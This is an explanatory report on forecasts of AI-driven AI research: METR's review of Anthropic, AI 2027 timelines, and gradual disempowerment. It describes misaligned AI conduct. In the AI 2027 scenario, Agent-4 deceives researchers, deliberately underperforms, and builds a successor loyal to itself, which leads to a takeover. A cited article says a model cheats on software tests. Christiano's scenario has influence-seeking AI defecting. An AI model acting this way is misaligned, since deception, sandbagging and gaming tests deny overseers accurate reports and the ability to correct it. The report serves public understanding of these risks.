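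Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own measures of how much AI contributes to their research. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic had said earlier that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

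None of these figures measures how much AI contributes to progress. If people keep the most important decisions, AI could lead a quarter of the work and still account for much less than a quarter of the improvement. The change since February is more informative than the level, because it suggests Anthropic is quickly finding more work that AI can lead. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to nearly full automation, plausibly by the end of 2027. This assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was, but a company would probably hand over the easiest work first.

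### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could say where a removal affected its conclusions but not what the removed evidence was. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. METR describes the evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

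Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious because faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk METR is worried about. But both reasons support secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

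METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. That is almost 2, but someone who read only the public version could have believed the figure was 1.3.

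METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. In May METR had complained that Anthropic's case overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The later study suggests that this speed-up has now happened.

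### How progress could feed on itself

A simple model can show when faster AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion. "Software performance" here means how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed number of chips. In the model, AI does all the research, so doubling software performance also doubles the amount of research done each month.

New ideas usually become harder to find, and a number, r, measures how fast this happens. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software performance doubles r times. To double performance once, the company must multiply its total research by 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one.

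If r is 1.5, this multiplier is about 0.79, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. If r is 0.7, the multiplier is about 1.35, and each doubling takes about a third longer. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| Months needed for | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second doubling | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Third doubling | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
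| Fourth doubling | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth doubling | 2.4 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| All five (32 times the performance) | 20 | 30 | 59 |

A modest difference in r therefore determines whether a thirty-twofold improvement takes under two years or about five. With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. That is impossible, so something would have to slow the process down before then, but the model does not show what or when.

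The need for chips to run experiments, which Christiano mentioned, is the factor most likely to slow progress. If labour and experiments contribute equally to research and the supply of chips stays fixed, twice as much AI labour produces only about 1.4 times as much research (the square root of two), and the multiplier becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2). With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 12 per cent longer than the last. Progress therefore slows gradually at the same value of r that produced an explosion before, and r would have to exceed 2 for the doubling times to shrink.

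This may overstate how much experiments slow research, since companies keep buying chips and better software can reduce the computing power some experiments need. It may also understate the slowdown, because if a new idea needs a month-long training run, extra AI researchers cannot shorten it. In the ten-week project, even infinitely fast staff would have to wait five weeks for the experiments.

### Evidence on the strength of the feedback

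METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed is not enough to work out r. A company might give its staff an excellent tool, progress twice as fast from then on, and never speed up again. One year of faster progress is too little to measure the feedback. Researchers would have to watch several generations of models to see whether each one shortened the wait for the next, and separate the effect of more research from that of more chips, which is difficult when a company adds both at once.

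METR saw no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of progress accelerating further, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more. KSL reports that the researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'", which is stronger than what METR claimed. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis of these limits, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR looked for each one.

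METR's result counts against those who expected AI to have little effect on the pace of AI research so far. METR's staff had thought a marked speed-up unlikely. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The upper end of his forecast is within the range METR considers plausible, so the study does not refute it.

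More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, warned about the same process in September 2026. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that they cited tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark are notable signatories because they work for companies that a slowdown would affect and know more than outsiders about unreleased models. But the extrapolations assume that the trend will continue, which is the point in dispute.

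That same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that an explosion was not imminent. In his reading, the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had stayed flat. This challenges a central assumption of the feedback model, that each better AI model is also a better researcher. If models improve only on tasks with clear answers, the feedback loop breaks.

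Naam wrote before METR published its figures for Anthropic's internal models, and results from one company's tests may not apply to another company. But his view and METR's could both be right, because AI could help people do research twice as fast by writing their code and setting up their experiments, without getting any better at deciding which experiments to run.

### The surge in mathematics

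AI research ability seems to have grown fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of its hardest tier in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that tier in September 2026.

OpenAI then moved from test problems to new results. In September it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

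The collection includes a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects, CM abelian varieties. Even if both are correct, neither settles the larger problem, because the Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger claim about the zeros and the Hodge conjecture covers many other objects. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a result is correct, provided that its formal statement matches the claim in the paper, which someone still has to check. Mathematicians must read the proofs that aren't in Lean and judge which of the 722 results matter. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of progress, though a model that produced even a few dozen correct and interesting ones would have done something no earlier system could.

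Christiano conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but some parts of it are almost as easy to check as mathematics. An AI system that rewrites a program to run faster on a chip can measure the gain within minutes and try again. A surge like the one in mathematics would probably happen in such work long before it happened in developing new training methods for the largest models, and the slower work would then limit the pace of AI research overall.

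It would probably also favour work that makes models more capable over work that makes them safer, because a computer can check whether a new model scores higher on a benchmark but not whether it would still accept correction once it was powerful enough to refuse.

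## AI 2027 and the forecasts of how much time remains

The best-known attempt to put dates on an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, and Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people read the scenario, including the US vice-president, JD Vance. By the end of 2025 its authors thought that events were moving more slowly than in their scenario. In November 2026 they concluded that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 after all, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic.

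### The scenario

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to build the next. By mid-2027 its agents do most of its research, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be without them. In August the US government realises that an intelligence explosion has begun. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes, says that 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at 50 times human speed, which equals the working time of 15 million people.

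In AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-4 has learned goals that differ from the ones its developer, OpenBrain, wrote down for it. Researchers find signs that it deceives them and does badly at some tasks on purpose. The news reaches the press in October, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to pause.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 then builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. People lose control at this point, in late 2027, without realising it. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes the AI killing them only around 2030, to make space for its own infrastructure.

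In the "slowdown" ending, researchers align the later models, but most people have no share in controlling them. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that power would go to somewhere between ten and a hundred technology executives and US officials. He thinks they would be too divided to become a crushing dictatorship, but he calls the result technofeudalism.

Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027* that he and his coauthors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then added the other branch to show a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. *AI 2027* therefore does not claim that its two endings are equally likely.

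Gary Marcus called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", The Independent reports. A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it had only ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of all ten coming true would be about 11 per cent. Lifland accepts the point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thinks specific hypotheses are worth working out even when each is unlikely.

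When Kokotajlo began writing in 2024, the schedule was close to his median forecast, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late. By publication, his median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were mostly later. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast case, quicker than about four in five of the futures they considered possible.

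### METR's time horizon

Many AI forecasts start from METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the human working time required for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR pays specialists to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

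METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's human testers also start each task without prior context, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project.

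The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through those two points, would give about two minutes at 95 per cent. METR does not publish figures for success rates that high because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

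In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent bar does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. Reliability matters a great deal when nobody checks the result, but less when a computer can check it, because a company can run several attempts and keep one that works. But more attempts would not have helped GPT-5 with the tasks it failed every time.

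### From 16 hours to a working month

METR estimated in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so going from 16 hours to a working month would take about 3.4 doublings.

The horizon's average doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 was seven months, but four months fits recent models better. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month 13.5 months after April 2026, when Anthropic introduced the model, or around May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that would take almost 24 months, until around March 2028. The gap is wider for longer tasks, with a working year of 2,000 hours reached in August 2028 at the faster rate and spring 2030 at the slower one.

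Both calculations assume a starting point of 16 hours, but METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it had few. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

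Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the interval spans about 15 months of progress, which is more than it would take to go from 16 hours to a working month.

METR replaced these readings in November. Its new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and some abilities have stayed on their exponential trend (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),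 citing The Information, gives models such as GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach a working month by about April 2027, close to the earlier of the two dates above.

The new report also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, so a one-month horizon on checkable work would not mean that AI could take over a month of a researcher's job.

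### Real work inside the companies

Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks of various lengths for their own staff. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible tasks. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

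Part of the gap comes from the speed of METR's human testers. Naam notes that an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast. The remaining factor of three or four may reflect how messy real work is.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or five doublings, it would only delay the forecasts, by 20 months at the faster rate. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If this continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will automate research. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

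### Forecasts from coding speed and revenue

Kokotajlo and Lifland were also dissatisfied with time horizons. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has a computer model that predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder, and people disagree about whether the horizon's doubling time will shrink. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two more methods in August.

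Their favourite method uses coding speed-up, or "uplift". Engineers who work twice as fast with AI have an uplift of 2, and an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. The method assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

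But nobody is sure of the present uplift. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey. In an experiment METR reported in February, the uplift was only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the real value in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, so disagreement about how useful AI is today can move the forecast by a year.

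The third method uses the revenue of AI companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likes this measure because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth in the total can accelerate even if no company's growth does. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

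For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But each method only sets how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, an automated coder requires. The rest of the model is the same, so an error there would make all three dates wrong.

### How the authors revised their dates

The AI 2027 forecasters postponed their dates in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own forecast as "around 2030". The group's new model put superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he was very uncertain and gave an 80 per cent chance to the 43 years from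 June 2027 to October 2070.

They also compared the scenario with events and put progress at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, Agent-4 would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of September 2027. In August 2026 they raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent, which would put Agent-4 between late 2027 and autumn 2028. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more lenient and found the scenario only about a month ahead of reality in September 2025.

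Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Coding uplift had reached only 17 per cent of what AI 2027 had predicted for that point. Revenue was at 80 per cent and has since exceeded the prediction. The scenario was most accurate about what companies would build and sell, and much too optimistic about how soon AI would help programmers.

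METR's study of Anthropic seemed to remove that weakness. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of reaching that level by November at less than 4 per cent.

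All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The simplest of their methods extrapolates "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when the authors keep only the simulated futures that contain the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

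A forecaster who sees something that had a 4 per cent chance should revise a great deal, but only as far as the observation can be trusted. If Anthropic's overall acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's part of it would be about 1.2. That would be less surprising, and the model would have kept the wrong futures. The authors say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that these affect the main conclusions. Their simplest method also assumes that research taste grows steadily, and ten days later METR reported that no model had designed a test METR's staff could use.

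Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also thinks people should have made much of this update months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

### The forecasts side by side

Other forecasts range from the late 2020s to the next century. Metaculus, a website, combines the predictions of many volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in spring 2026, and separately asked "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in late 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group.

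| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Fully automated AI research | No substantial slowdown | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | No substantial slowdown | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | Development as fast as is technically feasible | Median January 2030 |
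| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial slowdown | Median 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | None stated | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | None stated | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
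| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2116 |

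The AI Impacts survey is the clearest example of how much forecasts depend on the question asked. A machine that can do every task can do every task in an occupation, so the two milestones should be close together, but the researchers' answers were 69 years apart. That gap is three times as long as the one between Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050.

The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates is better justified, because the later question requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, among other things, and slow progress in robotics could delay that. Erdil's 2040 may also depend on physical work, since full automation would presumably include it.

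The expert panel's median date of 2050 needs another correction, because it assumes that such AI will arrive before 2100. The panel's median member gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and arrival becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and the panel's milestone is, if anything, easier than that. The panel also answered before METR's study appeared and, unlike the AI Futures Project, did not assume that nobody would slow development down. But these differences would have to account for more than 20 years to remove the disagreement.

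### Kokotajlo and Erdil on timing

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo discussed their disagreement in late November. They had estimated the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and their answers were about 20 per cent and over 50 per cent. Definitions cannot account for the gap, because both were answering the same question. Patel (2026), who hosted them in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Both thought either probability was high enough to need a serious plan.

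Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself many times over with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil gives such a "software-only singularity" a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher figure. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated first, after which progress would accelerate and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly.

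Erdil's position is compatible with continued progress in AI. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If the laundry robots arrive and superintelligence doesn't, Erdil's view will gain support, but one more year without superintelligence would not refute someone who put most of the remaining probability on 2028.

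### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, estimated a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive by about 2050. She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her forecast of spending on chips was good. But according to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, and they actually improved by 200 per cent. Over five years, a 30 per cent rate multiplies performance by less than 4, while a 200 per cent rate multiplies it by 243. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper about one image-recognition task.

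Survey forecasts have also moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts survey's date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Other forecasts expected progress too soon. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. In 2026 he erred in the other direction, expecting AI to speed up research much less than METR then estimated.

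Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is often cited in his favour. His own team says it aged remarkably well, though Second Thoughts quotes one team member admitting that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. Christiano now thinks his earlier dates for advanced AI were too late. These misses are a reason to forecast a wide range of years rather than a single one, but they don't show whether today's forecasts are too early or too late.

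### When it would be too late to act

The arrival of a capability and the last chance to act on it can be years apart. Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates, including the arrival of a particular system, the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027, people lose control within a few months, and they die around 2030. In that scenario, someone who waited for visible harm would be more than two years too late to prevent it.

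After METR's study, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Geoffrey Hinton has said there is "maybe a year" left to act. Lifland gave no probability, and neither man was forecasting that people will die in that time. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee complained about this kind of language because some people use "losing control" to mean extinction, while others mean something milder and more gradual. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

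The latest date at which an action would still be useful also depends on how long the action takes. A company can stop a training run within a day, while an international agreement may take years. If fully automated research arrived in September 2027 and an agreement took two years, governments would have needed to begin negotiating by September 2025. Theft, which also worries Christiano, could make the deadline earlier. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

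If AI reaches dangerous capabilities later, the delay helps only if people use the extra time. Mowshowitz warns against plans that would take too long if AI advanced quickly in 2027, and also against plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later. A company that stopped all its other safety work to prepare for next summer could have more powerful models in 2030 but no new ways to test them.

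## Gradual disempowerment and control by a few people

People could also lose power over decades, without an intelligence explosion or an attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they cannot function without people's work, taxes, consent and military service. If AI can meet these needs more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

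Kulveit and colleagues think people keep institutions serving human interests in two ways. They do it deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. They also do it without trying, because institutions depend on their workers and taxpayers and can't ruin them without ruining themselves. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

Christiano had described a similar process in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints. Christiano expected human reasoning to gradually lose influence to systems that pursue such measures, while people actually got richer for a while. In the second half of his essay, AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating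 during a crisis, and people suddenly lose control. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose control without a sudden crisis or any AI system seeking power, and aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep people in charge.

### The economy

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have it because someone pays for their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI may do both, which might leave no harder work for people to move on to.

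Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would be slower and more expensive than rivals that didn't. The shift from people to AI could start before AI is good enough to replace them, because firms and students have little reason to invest in skills they expect AI to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people have much less influence on what the economy produces, even if they are richer. For example, if their spending doubled while the whole economy grew twentyfold, their share of spending would fall from 70 to 7 per cent. Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs. AI companies could outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

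### Culture

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. Harmful ideas still spread, but a belief that destroyed the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly read material themselves, so an idea could spread without benefiting the people who hold it. By testing thousands of messages, AI could also find persuasive ones faster than people learn to resist them.

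Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, the hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models behave like Sydney. Sydney shows that machines can preserve a cultural pattern nobody designed, but people spread it because they found it fascinating. Culture that spreads mainly among AI systems, with little human interest, is still largely a prediction.

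### The state

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and enforce decisions. Kulveit and colleagues say this dependence helped produce mass education and voting rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, autocratic governments needed educated workers, and two generations later both countries had become democracies. States that live on oil revenue have been freer to ignore their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to act against a crowd, which limits what even a dictator can order.

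A hypothetical example shows how AI could remove these limits. A state spends $100 billion a year, and protesters demand a reform that would cost it $10 billion. They threaten a strike that would reduce the taxes the state collects from people by a quarter.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's work and spending | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on companies, after AI mostly AI firms | $20 billion | $90 billion |
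| Cost of the strike to the state | $20 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cost of the reform | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| People needed for policing | 100,000 | 2,000 |

Before AI, the government saves money by giving in to the strike, but afterwards it saves money by refusing. If the protests turn into a revolt, it no longer has to worry that tens of thousands of police officers will side with the crowd, because machines do the policing and only 2,000 people run them. The AI firms have gained the influence that the citizens lost. If the largest firm pays a third of the AI firms' taxes, it can threaten to leave, which would cost the state 30 billion dollars, more than the strike ever did.

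The example leaves out elections. Citizens who can still vote the government out do not need to strike. Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. AI would probably make the state much richer, so it could afford the reform more easily. In the example, citizens lose the means to force an unwilling government to help them, so they would depend on elections and on the goodwill of whoever runs the machines.

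### How the losses reinforce each other

An institution that makes up for the failures of another can gain power over the people it helps. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their livelihood just as it was ceasing to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would need power over what they see and say, and it could misuse that power.

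Influence also spreads from one area to another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies have a similar reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more on politics and persuasion.

The same links could also work in people's favour. Voters who are still well informed can elect governments that tax AI firms and use the money to fund independent courts and media. Kulveit and colleagues show that the links between institutions don't automatically protect people, but not that a decline in one area will usually spread faster than people can repair it.

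### Could AI advisers protect people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily bad. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so if AI is aligned, not handing over control could be a grave mistake. A participant in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that if developers can cheaply make each AI system serve its user, people can ask their systems whether trouble is coming and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.

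Another participant doubted that such advice would make people wiser. Someone may want a good future and also not want anyone to question their religion or politics. An adviser may be unable to help with the first wish unless it ignores the second, and ignoring it would mean starting to steer the person. Kulveit replied that an AI could reach very bad conclusions if it tried to work out what a person with conflicting values "really" wants, though he admitted that current systems sometimes do this surprisingly sanely.

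*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an AI that can only give advice but whose influence can grow. If the AI pursues something other than its user's interests, the user can lose control while still making every decision. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes leaving a decision to AI from being disempowered by it. For example, someone who lets a chatbot plan a holiday may get exactly the holiday they wanted. The study predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their output fits human values less well, work could drift away from what people want while people still hold the jobs, and a count of jobs lost to AI would not show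 this.

### Owners and voters

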